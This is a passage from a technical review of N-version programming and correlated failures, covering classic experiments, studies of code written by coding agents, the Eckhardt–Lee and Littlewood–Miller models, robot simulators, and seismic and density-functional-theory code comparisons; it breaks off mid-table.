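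For reliable programs, adding a second version cut the probability of an undetected failure by a factor of around 100 on average. For unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. One explanation would fit both results. Suppose a second program misses about 1% of the first one's failures because some inputs are difficult for every programmer. If each program fails on one input in ten, the second would already miss about 10% of the first one's failures by chance, so the extra 1% makes little difference. If each fails on one in 10,000, a second version would bring a 10,000-fold gain if failures were independent, but the difficult inputs limit it to about 100-fold. A second version would then be worth having at any level of reliability, but multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate joint failures by a larger factor as the programs improved.

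Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) gave a further, modest gain. Van der Meulen also tried run-time checks, which test whether an output is plausible. They helped less than a second program did, and less consistently, because it was largely luck whether a check matched the mistakes programmers had made.

The sample is far larger than any earlier one, but nobody controlled how the programs were written. Programmers chose which problems to try, and many gave up. The website told them whether an answer was wrong, so they could keep resubmitting until it was right, which is not how people debug flight software. The programs were also very short.

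### Several versions or one good one

Writing three versions of a program costs roughly three times as much as writing one, so a fair comparison would spend the same money on improving a single version. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are still the better choice, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton compared the gain in reliability from replacing an ordinary program with a state-of-the-art one to the gain from replacing it with a vote of three ordinary programs. If extra care makes a program five times as reliable and voting makes the system 19 times as reliable, as it did on average in the 1986 data, the money is better spent on three programs. Hatton expected the advantage of using several versions to grow as the required reliability rose.

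Littlewood and colleagues objected to that last step in their paper of 2000, which has the same title. It assumes that voting helps more as the versions get better. The 1986 data mostly agree, since the benefit rose to 47-fold once the nine worst programs were gone. The NASA data point the other way. Littlewood and colleagues split them by the state of the sensors, which made the task easier or harder:

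| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the run | Single version, failures per million | Vote of three, failures per million | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2-fold |
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4-fold |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 5-fold |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3-fold |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64-fold |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12-fold |

Voting helped least where single versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to test this relationship, and the NASA comparison is especially loose because the rows differ in task as well as reliability. In their own preliminary modelling, dependence between versions could increase or decrease as the programs improved. This is enough to reject the claim that several versions are always better than one, but not to establish the reverse.

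Bishop looks at the same choice as a gamble on getting programs with no faults at all. If each program has probability p of being fault-free, then at least two out of three are fault-free with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

At p = 0.5 the formula also gives 0.5, so three programs are no safer than one. At p = 0.9 the risk of failure falls from 10% to 2.8%, and at p = 0.99 it falls from 1% to 0.03%. Voting therefore reduces the risk by a larger factor when the programs are already good. The formula also assumes independence, in that a fault in one program does not make a fault in another more likely. It is pessimistic in counting any two faulty programs as a failure, since their faults may never show on the same input.

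In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha found that spending a limited development budget on one reliable version is almost always better than splitting it among three whose outputs are put to a vote.

A robotics group rarely has to make this choice about simulators, because someone else has usually already paid for the second one. The cost argument has also weakened for ordinary software now that it can be written by coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and correct programs with little supervision.

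### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the launch specification, word for word, to five agent systems running 23 different models. Each combination of system and model made one attempt each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave at least one wrong answer in 200 random acceptance cases. They ran the remaining 48 programs on a million random inputs and checked the answers against those of a new Python program, which had been tested with 82 unit tests.

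Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex. The worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when independence predicts 115. The figures for each language are more revealing:

| Group | Versions | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |
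| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |

Three separate groups are unlikely to have arrived at 419 by coincidence, which suggests that one family of faults affected all three languages. Shape of Code's recount of the same data gives totals of 424 to 426, again almost equal. Ron and colleagues also counted 121 pairs of versions that failed on exactly the same inputs. Sixteen versions with identical failures would make 120 such pairs, and the breakdown by language fits eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal. Two more versions seem to have failed on the same 419 inputs and on others, making 18 in all.

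The most common mistake Ron and colleagues found was geometric. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle over 90°. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle gives the wrong answer.

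Ron and colleagues attribute the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but that description suits a rarer fault better. Two conditions involve an angle, and a program can measure either that angle or the one on the other side of the lines. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does with the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires, and the specification does not state which angle to use. The circle mistake looks more like the human programmers' trouble with points on a straight line, because the requirement is clear enough and an obvious shortcut is wrong.

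When one of the agents' versions failed on an input, another version chosen at random also failed on it about 15% of the time. The figure for the students was 1.8%, so by this measure the agents' failures were much more correlated. The number of inputs on which two or more versions failed was 3.7 times the expected number for the agents, compared with about ten times for the students in 1986. This ratio makes the agents' failures look less correlated, but it counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or 18. The single worst program also inflated the agents' expected number, accounting for about 85 of the 115.

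Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and found that voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Hardly any group failed about 131 times, though. In 68% of the groups the vote never failed, and nearly all the others failed on the same 419 inputs because at least two of their members had the circle mistake. If 18 of the 48 versions have that mistake, 5,406 groups contain at least two of them, which gives a mean of 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131, as reported.

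A single version chosen at random had a 56% chance of never failing, so voting raised the chance of a perfect record by 12 percentage points. Voting also limited the worst case, since no group failed more than 419 times. But for a group with two faulty programs and one perfect one, voting was worse than using the perfect program alone.

Programs shared this family of faults even when they were written in different languages or by different models, including models from different companies. Of the 121 pairs with identical failures, 81 were in different languages and 87 came from different agent systems. Ron and colleagues mention shared training data as one possible reason. They ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the same agent varies between attempts.

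### Twelve models and 224 problems

If an experiment uses only one specification, a single difficulty in it may decide the result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, avoided this by using 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust from three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination make about 200,000 programs. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had screened programs with acceptance tests.

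On average, each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge-case tests, which used inputs such as the largest allowed value. For each pair of programs, the researchers counted the tests that both failed, subtracted the number expected by chance, and divided the difference by its standard deviation. Suppose two programs each fail three tests out of ten. The expected number of shared failures by chance is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3.

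On ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04, and 66% of pairs departed significantly from independence. On edge cases, the average was 3.39, and 72% of pairs did. Part of the rise in the average comes from the larger number of edge-case tests. Two programs that fail on exactly the same tests can score at most 3 on the ten ordinary tests, but up to about 4.4 on the 21 edge cases. The averages are roughly 68% and 77% of those maximums, so failures did align more on edge cases, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores. This matters for planning because a plan that pushes a robot to its limits is more like an edge case than an ordinary test.

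The baseline treats every test as equally hard. If some tests are harder than others, two programs will tend to fail the same ones even if their authors had nothing in common, and this will show up as correlation in the score. The cause of the shared failures doesn't matter to someone relying on the second program as a check.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the benefit of voting by dividing the actual gain in reliability by the gain expected if failures were independent. Suppose, in round numbers, that single programs are right 88% of the time and that a vote of five would be right 95% of the time if their failures were independent. A vote that is right 91% of the time gains three of the seven possible points, a ratio of 0.43.

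| Programs that vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Asking a model to be unconventional apparently did not make it fail in unusual places. The gain also depended a good deal on which models were combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five, while some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing.

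These results also bear on the argument between Hatton and Sha. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97 when their programs voted, but GPT-OSS reached 0.98 alone. No combination beat the best single model. This favours using one good version, if somebody knows which version is good. Nogueira and colleagues could identify it because they had the right answers. A user without those answers might still prefer a vote, to guard against picking a bad model.

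The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to see what had gone wrong. In one problem, programs had to work out which cells of a grid were connected. Thirty-four faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared an underlying mistake. They relied on totals, such as the dimensions of the grid, and ignored how the cells were arranged. The NASA programs, by contrast, had failed together because of different mistakes. The number of distinct mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how often two programs will fail together.

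Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but that several programs from one strong model still tended to fail on the same tests. A program from a stronger model may therefore be a better check on a different model's program without being a better check on another program from the same model. The study left out the largest models, partly because of cost.

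### Comparing the designs

The published results of four of the experiments are detailed enough to calculate how often a randomly chosen second version fails on an input where the first failed. The table compares this rate with the rate expected if versions failed independently.

| Experiment | Versions | Second version also fails | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1.8% | 0.05% |
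| NASA | 20 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Hong Kong | 34 | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Coding agents | 48 | about 15% | 0.03% |

The average second version was a useful check in every case, but its usefulness varied by a factor of about 200. The Hong Kong teams wrote new programs for the same problem as the NASA teams, but only the NASA programs failed together more often than expected by chance, so the problem alone does not determine the size of this excess.

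A few programs largely determine each of these averages. When one of the 18 agent-written versions failed on one of the 419 inputs, another version chosen at random had a 36% chance of failing too. Outside those inputs, the agents' programs shared only ten failures in a million. Ron and colleagues might have reported almost no correlation if the specification had not included enclosing circles.

Experiments with one specification and a million inputs can detect failures that happen once in 100,000 runs, but they cannot show how typical that specification is. Nogueira and colleagues' 224 problems give a better idea of what is typical, but about 30 tests per problem reveal little about programs that fail once in 1,000 inputs. Nogueira and colleagues also deliberately left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models. Van der Meulen's collection lies in between, with many problems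 and thousands of inputs for each, but little is known about how people wrote the programs.

Twenty-seven of the agent-written programs agreed with Ron and colleagues' reference program on all one million inputs. As in the 1986 experiment, this comparison could not have exposed a mistake that a program shared with the reference.

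## Why separate development does not make failures independent

Two of the NASA programs failed together on at least 20,000 inputs, apparently because of unrelated mistakes made at different universities. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) how this kind of result can occur without contact between the teams. If some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will tend to fail on the same ones.

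### A random input and a random program

The model treats both the input and the program as random. Inputs arrive according to the demand profile. Before a team starts work, nobody knows which program it will write or which faults will be in it, so Eckhardt and Lee describe development as a random draw from all the programs that people could write to the specification, some of them more likely than others. Littlewood and colleagues admit in their review that this is an unusual idea and that nobody would ever know the probabilities, but it allows an exact definition of a hard input.

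The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input x. If 1,000 teams each wrote a version and 30 of the versions failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.03. θ(x) depends on the development process as well as the input, since better tools or testing could make the same input less difficult.

Suppose that two teams work in complete isolation, so that one draw has no effect on the other. On a given input x, the probability that both versions fail is then

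P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

On each single input, therefore, the versions do fail independently. In use, however, the input varies. Let E stand for the average over the demand profile. One version fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

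The first term is what the multiplication argument predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. It is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur, and Eckhardt and Lee think this unlikely in most applications. Dividing by E[θ] gives the probability that the second version fails on an input where the first has failed:

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

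Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If somebody picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails raises the probability of the second condition from 50% to 60%, and so raises the other coin's chance of tails from 50% to 52%. In the same way, when one version fails, the input is probably hard, and so more likely to defeat the other version too.

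Rare failures are therefore not necessarily independent. If θ is zero on almost every input and 0.3 on a few, the versions are very reliable but their failures are strongly dependent. Versions with a θ of 0.3 on every input would be very unreliable, but they would fail independently.

### An example with five inputs

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A team writes program 1 with probability 0.1, program 2 with 0.2, program 3 with 0.4 and program 4 with 0.3.

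| Input | Share of all inputs | Programs that fail on it | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 99% | None | 0 |
| b | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.4% | 2 and 3 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.45% | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.7 |
| e | 0.05% | 4 | 0.3 |

The difficulty of input d, for instance, is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Weighting each difficulty by its input's share gives the average failure probability of one version:

E[θ] = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058

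Doing the same with the squares gives the probability that two versions fail together:

E[θ²] = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037

Multiplying the two failure probabilities would put the probability that both versions fail at 0.0058² = 0.0000336, which is too low by a factor of 110. When the first version fails, the second fails too with probability 0.0037/0.0058, or about 0.64.

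The 0.64 comes almost entirely from inputs c and d. Together they make up 0.85% of all inputs but cause about 96% of the first version's failures. If the first version has failed, the input was almost certainly c or d, and most programs fail on each of these inputs.

### More versions and better versions

The difficulties in that example are extreme, but Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case, in which 98.98% of inputs cause no version to fail and even the hardest inputs cause only one version in ten to fail. A single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but with these varying difficulties it takes 17 versions.

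With the same difficulties, the second version in a pair would fail on about 3% of the inputs where the first fails. The averages in Knight and Leveson's data (1.8%) and NASA's (2.6%) are close to this, so mild differences in difficulty could account for them.

Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable. If an input defeats 60% of all possible versions, a single version fails on it with probability 0.6, and a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.648. The rule that every simulator must pass a plan avoids this problem. If a bad plan has difficulty θ = 0.6, two simulators both pass it with probability 0.36, and three all pass it with probability 0.216. But if every simulator people might build would pass a particular bad plan, θ is 1 for that plan and adding simulators does not help.

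The model also helps explain Hatton's disagreement with Littlewood and colleagues over whether using several versions helps more as the versions improve. Suppose that a fraction f of inputs is hard, all with the same difficulty d, and that the rest never cause failures. One version fails with probability fd and two fail together with probability fd², so the second version also fails on a fraction d of the first one's failures, however rare the hard inputs are. Better development could make a single version fail 100 times less often in either of two ways. If it makes hard inputs 100 times rarer, joint failures also become 100 times rarer, but if it makes each hard input 100 times less difficult, joint failures become 10,000 times rarer.

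Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) point out in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* that extrapolations from experiments depend heavily on which ratio is assumed to stay constant. In the 1986 data, the average pair of versions from different universities failed together on about 11 inputs in a million. This was 30 times the rate expected under independence and 1/64 of the rate for a single version. Suppose each version failed one hundredth as often. If the pair's failure rate were still 30 times the rate expected under independence, the pair would fail about once in a billion inputs. If it were still 1/64 of the single-version rate, the pair would fail about once in ten million. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that would justify choosing either assumption.

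### Two methods of development

Eckhardt and Lee's two versions come from the same process, so whatever is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the processes differ. A project manager might require one team to use a different programming language or a different kind of testing from the other, which is called *forced diversity*. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and

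P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if inputs that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B, and negative if they tend to be easy under method B. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, there can be fewer joint failures than expected by chance.

As a small example, take two equally common kinds of input:

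| | Difficulty on the first kind | Difficulty on the second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Method B | 1% | 3% | 2% |

If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 4 inputs in 10,000. Two versions written by method A fail together on 5 in 10,000, which is the average of 3% × 3% for one kind of input and 1% × 1% for the other. With one version from each method, the product is 3% × 1% for both kinds of input, so they fail together on 3 in 10,000, and the covariance between the two methods' failure probabilities is −0.0001.

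It is doubtful that failures are negatively correlated in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the 1986 data and a negative one in an experiment in which Knight and Ammann had deliberately planted errors in programs. The pairs of PODS faults that could only push the output in opposite directions are another example of negative correlation. Littlewood and colleagues call the planted-error case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

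Forced diversity can be worthwhile even if the covariance is positive. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, compares three ways of making a pair. Let qAA be the probability of joint failure if both versions come from method A, qBB if both come from method B, and qAB if there is one of each. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

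qAB ≤ (qAA + qBB)/2

A manager who does not know which method is better does at least as well, on average, by using a different method for each version as by picking one at random for both. If two versions from method A would make as good a pair as two from method B, a pair with one version from each is at least as good. But if method A is better on every input, two versions from method A make the best pair.

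Popov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the chance of getting at least one program without faults. Suppose method A produces a faulty program 10% of the time and method B 50% of the time. If one team uses each method, the chance that both programs are faulty is 5%. If each team tosses a coin to choose its method, each program has a 30% chance of being faulty, and the chance that both are faulty is 9%. Leaving the choice to the teams is better only if they choose method A more than about 69% of the time. Requiring different methods therefore mainly protects against not knowing which method suits the job.

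### The fast model and the checking simulator

Littlewood and Miller's model fits a fast model and a checking simulator better than Eckhardt and Lee's does, because the fast model's developers aim for speed and the simulator's developers aim for detail. The way the verdicts are combined is also similar, because either simulator can stop a plan, much as either of two versions can shut down a plant in the systems Littlewood and colleagues concentrate on.

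For a simulator, let θ(x) be the probability of a false pass on plan x. Designing the checking simulator to do well where the fast model does badly does not necessarily make the covariance between their θ(x) values negative, as an invented example shows. Out of 1,000 plans, 960 are sound. In another 20, a foot would slip on the real robot, and the last 20 require more torque than the knee motors can produce.

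| Kind of bad plan | Plans | Passed by fast model | Passed by checking simulator | Passed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot slips | 20 | 18 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Knee overloaded | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| All bad plans | 40 | 28 | 12 | 6.8 |

The last column assumes that the two simulators' mistakes are unrelated within each kind of plan. Among the 40 bad plans, independence would give 28 × 12/40 = 8.4 double false passes. The figure of 6.8 is lower, so the covariance is negative. Among all 1,000 plans, independence would give 28 × 12/1,000 = 0.34. The figure of 6.8 is 20 times that, so the covariance is positive. The sign changes because the other 960 plans are sound and cannot get false passes. Including them makes the simulators' false passes look strongly related, since they all fall on the 40 bad plans.

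The sign of the covariance therefore depends on which plans we count. It matters less than the probability that the checking simulator passes a bad plan that the fast model has already passed, which here is 6.8/28, or 24%. From the checking simulator's rate of 12 false passes in 1,000 plans alone, we would have expected 1.2%. The 24% depends on the kinds of bad plan that the planner's search returns. It would be 10% if they all involved slipping and 50% if they all overloaded the knees.

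None of these numbers can come from theory. The models show that building the simulators differently could reduce the number of bad plans that pass in both, perhaps below what we would expect if the simulators' errors on bad plans were independent. Only comparisons with real trials can show whether it does.

### Teams that are not isolated

Both models assume that the teams are isolated, but real teams read the same textbooks, use the same tools and receive the same corrections to the specification. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, worked out which of these shared influences make the models invalid.

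Two teams with a common education can still draw their programs independently, given that shared background. If every programmer learned geometry from a book that neglects a special case, that case is hard for all of them, and θ is high there. The original formulas still hold, and their variance or covariance term already includes the book's effect.

Chance events that affect both teams can keep the versions from failing independently even on a single input. Suppose that the specification is ambiguous about an input, and that there is a 50% chance that the project manager notices and sends both teams a clarification. Each version fails on the input with probability 0.1 if the teams get the clarification and 0.5 if they don't. Averaged over the two cases, the difficulty is 0.3, so if the versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.3² = 0.09. But both teams get the clarification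 or neither does, so the true probability of a joint failure is (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13. Salako and Strigini show that such shared events add a third term to Littlewood and Miller's formula, the average over all inputs of the extra covariance that the events cause.

For teams using the same method, this term is never negative, so Eckhardt and Lee's warning applies even more strongly to teams that are not isolated. Salako and Strigini prove that, when the methods are the same, replacing a shared random influence with two separate ones of the same kind is never worse on average. For example, generating a separate set of test cases for each version is at least as good as generating one set by the same procedure and using it for both. If the methods differ, the result still holds whenever the influence moves both teams' difficulties in the same direction, as a later deadline probably would by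 giving both teams more time. In simulation, a measurement of the ground's friction is a shared influence of this kind if both groups use it. Two separate, equally good measurements would be less likely to make both simulators wrong together.

Isolating the teams can still be a mistake, because it may also cut off useful communication. In the example of the ambiguous input, if the manager never sent clarifications, the probability that both versions fail would be 0.5² = 0.25, nearly twice the 0.13 with a shared clarification that might not arrive. If the manager always noticed the ambiguity, it would be 0.01. The clarification makes the versions' failures more alike in one sense, but it prevents so many failures that both versions are much less likely to fail together. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner partly because it judged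 that isolating the teams would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

Contact between teams can also be designed to make their choices differ. Salako and Strigini suggest that a manager could let the teams choose any algorithms, as long as they don't choose the same one. One team's choice then affects the other's, which breaks the assumption of isolation but might produce a negative covariance. They have no general rule for deciding whether a particular channel of communication will do more good than harm.

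### Averages and a particular pair

All of these formulas give averages over programs that teams might write. A user has one particular pair, and it may be nothing like the average. The example with five inputs is small enough to list every pair:

| Programs in the pair | Probability of getting this pair | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both from 2 and 3 | 36% | 8,500 |
| 1 and 1 | 1% | 5,500 |
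| 1 with 2 or 3 | 12% | 4,500 |
| 4 and 4 | 9% | 500 |
| 4 with any other | 42% | 0 |

Pairs fail together at an average rate of 3,700 per million, but no individual pair has that rate. The most common outcome is a pair that never fails together. The next most common is a pair in which the second version exposes none of the first one's failures, because programs 2 and 3 fail on exactly the same inputs.

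Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular versions may fail on entirely separate inputs even if, on average, versions from the same process fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which does not show that the coin is biased.

Highly reliable pairs are likely to be at one extreme or the other. Salako shows that the failures of two particular versions have a positive covariance if

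P(both fail) × P(both are right) > P(only A fails) × P(only B fails)

Suppose two versions each fail on 100 of a million inputs. Independence would require them to share a hundredth of a failing input. If they share just one, they fail together 100 times as often as independent versions would. If they share none, the covariance of their failures is slightly negative. Knight and Leveson's cross-university pairs followed this pattern. Popov and colleagues count 54 pairs in which both versions failed but never on the same input, and 36 that shared failures, all with a positive correlation.

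The average also exaggerates how much a second version improves the chance of never failing. In the same data, the mean failure rate of pairs was 1/64 that of single versions, but the share that failed at least once in the million inputs fell only 3.5-fold, from 78% of single versions to 22% of pairs. That share may be more relevant to someone who needs a robot to survive every plan it carries out.

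A new project cannot realistically estimate the difficulty function. Estimating θ for even one input requires running many separately written programs on it, and two versions are too few to show whether 1% or 60% of the versions that might have been written would fail on that input. The idea of drawing versions at random also fits simulators poorly. There are only a few widely used physics engines, their developers read each other's papers, and some simulators contain the same engine, so a thousand separate attempts at the same simulator are harder to imagine than a thousand student programs.

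Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the level of dependence rather than assume it. Popov and colleagues treat independence as an arbitrary standard, because the finished pair's failure rate is what matters. Two versions that each fail once in a million inputs, and fail together 30 times as often as independence predicts, would still fail together on only three inputs in 100 billion.

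Popov and colleagues also identify a benefit of separate development that remains even if the programs' failures are completely dependent. Suppose that each of two projects has a 10% chance of producing a program that fails on more than one input in 10,000. The two programs cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so their joint failure rate can exceed one in 10,000 only if both of their individual rates do. If the success of one project is unrelated to the success of the other, the chance of this is at most 1%.

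This argument requires the quality of the two products to be independent, which is easier to believe than that their failures are independent. Popov and colleagues find this reasonable for products from separate vendors that can show separate histories. For simulators, it means that two are unlikely to both have unusually bad contact models. If both simulators contain PhysX, or take their torque limits from the same motor test, they share that part of their history, and the 1% would not apply to errors from those sources.

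## Scientific codes and climate models written by separate groups

Scientific codes rarely have a trusted reference program like those in the software experiments, because scientists mostly use them to calculate things they cannot easily measure. Researchers can run two codes on the same problem to see how much the results differ, but they need real-world observations to find out how wrong the results are. Where they have made both comparisons, the disagreement between codes and the error against observations can differ in size by a factor of ten or more.

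### Nine seismic packages

Oil companies search for oil and gas under the sea by sending sound into the rock and recording the echoes. The raw recordings usually contain at least as much noise as signal, so software puts them through about 30 mathematical steps to produce an image of the rock layers. Competing companies wrote this software in secret but took many of the steps from the same published mathematics. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts saw that this commercial rivalry had created an N-version experiment without anyone having to fund one. They published the results in *How accurate is scientific software?* (1994), and *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) gives a further account.

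Hatton and Roberts tested nine packages, all written in Fortran. A package typically had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment used about 150,000. Each package processed the same marine survey, and a 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting. Fourteen steps used published algorithms. After each of these, Hatton and Roberts averaged the packages' results at every point in the data and measured how far each package's results were from that average. A spread of about 5% on this scale is visible to the eye.

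After reading the data from tape, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, about the limit of the arithmetic they used. By the fourth comparison point the spread was about 8%, and between the sixth and the tenth it was mostly between 30% and 100%. A step that compressed the data reduced the spread to about 20%, but it was back to around 100% by the fourteenth point, where a geologist would start to interpret the image. Many results were also shifted by one or two time samples, a typical sign of an off-by-one error in an array index. Hatton and Roberts corrected these shifts before measuring anything else, so the figures don't include them.

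In their 1994 abstract, which Wilson reprints in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), they report that disagreement grows by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. A single step takes about 5,000 lines, so at that rate 14 steps would produce a spread of about 18%. The final spread in Hatton's 1997 account is much larger, so the rate is probably only a rough average.

Hatton also compared the disagreement with other sources of variation:

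| Comparison | Significant figures in agreement |
|---|---|
| Single-precision arithmetic | 6 |
| One package on different computers and compilers | 4 |
| One package as its developers keep changing it | 1–2 |
| Separately written packages | 1 |

Differences between computers therefore explain little of the disagreement. The third row is more surprising, because a package could differ from its own later versions almost as much as from a competing package. Geologists needed about three significant figures to place a well reliably, and Hatton estimated that the differences could put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

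To find the cause, Hatton and Roberts reported some of the discrepancies to the developers. Each time, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. The faults had been in the packages for some time, even though all the companies had written testing policies. This is strong evidence that faults caused those discrepancies, but Hatton mentions only "several" such cases, and other discrepancies may have had other causes. The spread was two to seven times as large in a further 20 steps, which used the companies' own algorithms and left more room for interpretation.

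The differences followed the structure of the underlying data rather than being random, and the packages' results fell into distinct groups, with a few outliers. The package furthest from the rest changed from step to step, so no single package accounted for the differences. Wilson takes this to mean that developers of different packages made similar mistakes. The grouping would fit that explanation, but packages could also form a group because their developers had made the same defensible choice. In either case, a geologist could easily mistake a structured error for a feature of the rock, which is less likely with random noise.

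Each correction brought the packages' results closer together. But Hatton points out in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that nobody could tell what they were converging on, because the rock was out of reach and drilling would disturb it.

A more recent comparison found similar disagreement in software that maps the seafloor from the strength of sonar echoes. Wilson describes a 2019 study by Mashkoor Malik and colleagues, who asked the developers of several packages for intermediate results from the same data. Maps from different packages can differ by more than five decibels, roughly a threefold difference in echo intensity. The study found large differences even in the values the packages produced just after reading the raw data, a stage at which the seismic packages had agreed almost perfectly. Some differences came from how the packages did a calculation, and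 others from different assumptions about the science.

In the physics of solids, separately written codes agree far more closely.

### Fifteen codes and one approximation

*Density-functional theory* is a method for calculating the properties of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. Following the interactions of every electron in a solid is far too complicated, so the theory uses the overall density of electrons instead. This is exact in principle, but nobody knows the full form of one part of the energy, the *exchange–correlation functional*, so physicists have to approximate it. One popular approximation is PBE, named after John Perdew, Kieron Burke and Matthias Ernzerhof.

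Choosing a functional fixes the equations, so every code that solves them correctly should give the same answer, even if the functional is poor. Physicists therefore distinguish *precision*, how closely a code solves the chosen equations, from *accuracy*, how closely the result matches experiment.

*Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) describes a joint project in which 69 developers and expert users measured the precision of their codes. They ran 15 codes in 40 variants on crystals of 71 elements, all with the PBE functional. For each crystal, a code calculated the energy at several volumes. The volume with the lowest energy is the crystal's predicted volume under no pressure, and how sharply the energy rises on either side of it shows how hard the crystal is to compress.

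To compare the energy curves of two codes, a and b, the group lined up their lowest points and calculated

Δ = √( ∫ [E_b(V) − E_a(V)]² dV / 0.12V₀ )

where E is the energy per atom, V₀ is the average of the two codes' lowest-energy volumes, and the integral runs from 6% below V₀ to 6% above it. Δ is therefore a typical vertical distance between the two curves. The unit is the millielectronvolt (meV) per atom, and the overall score for a pair of codes is the average over all 71 crystals.

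The most precise codes are the *all-electron* codes, which calculate every electron explicitly. The largest Δ between any two of them was 1.0 meV per atom, equivalent to an average difference of 0.38% in volume. Lejaeghere and colleagues converted differences between careful experiments on copper, silver and gold into the same measure and also got 1.0 meV per atom.

An earlier review, Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues (2014), in *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions*, had already compared two faster codes, VASP and GPAW, with the all-electron code WIEN2k, and one of them with experiment. Together, the two studies show how much larger the error of the functional is than the differences between codes:

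| Comparison | Δ (meV per atom) |
|---|---|
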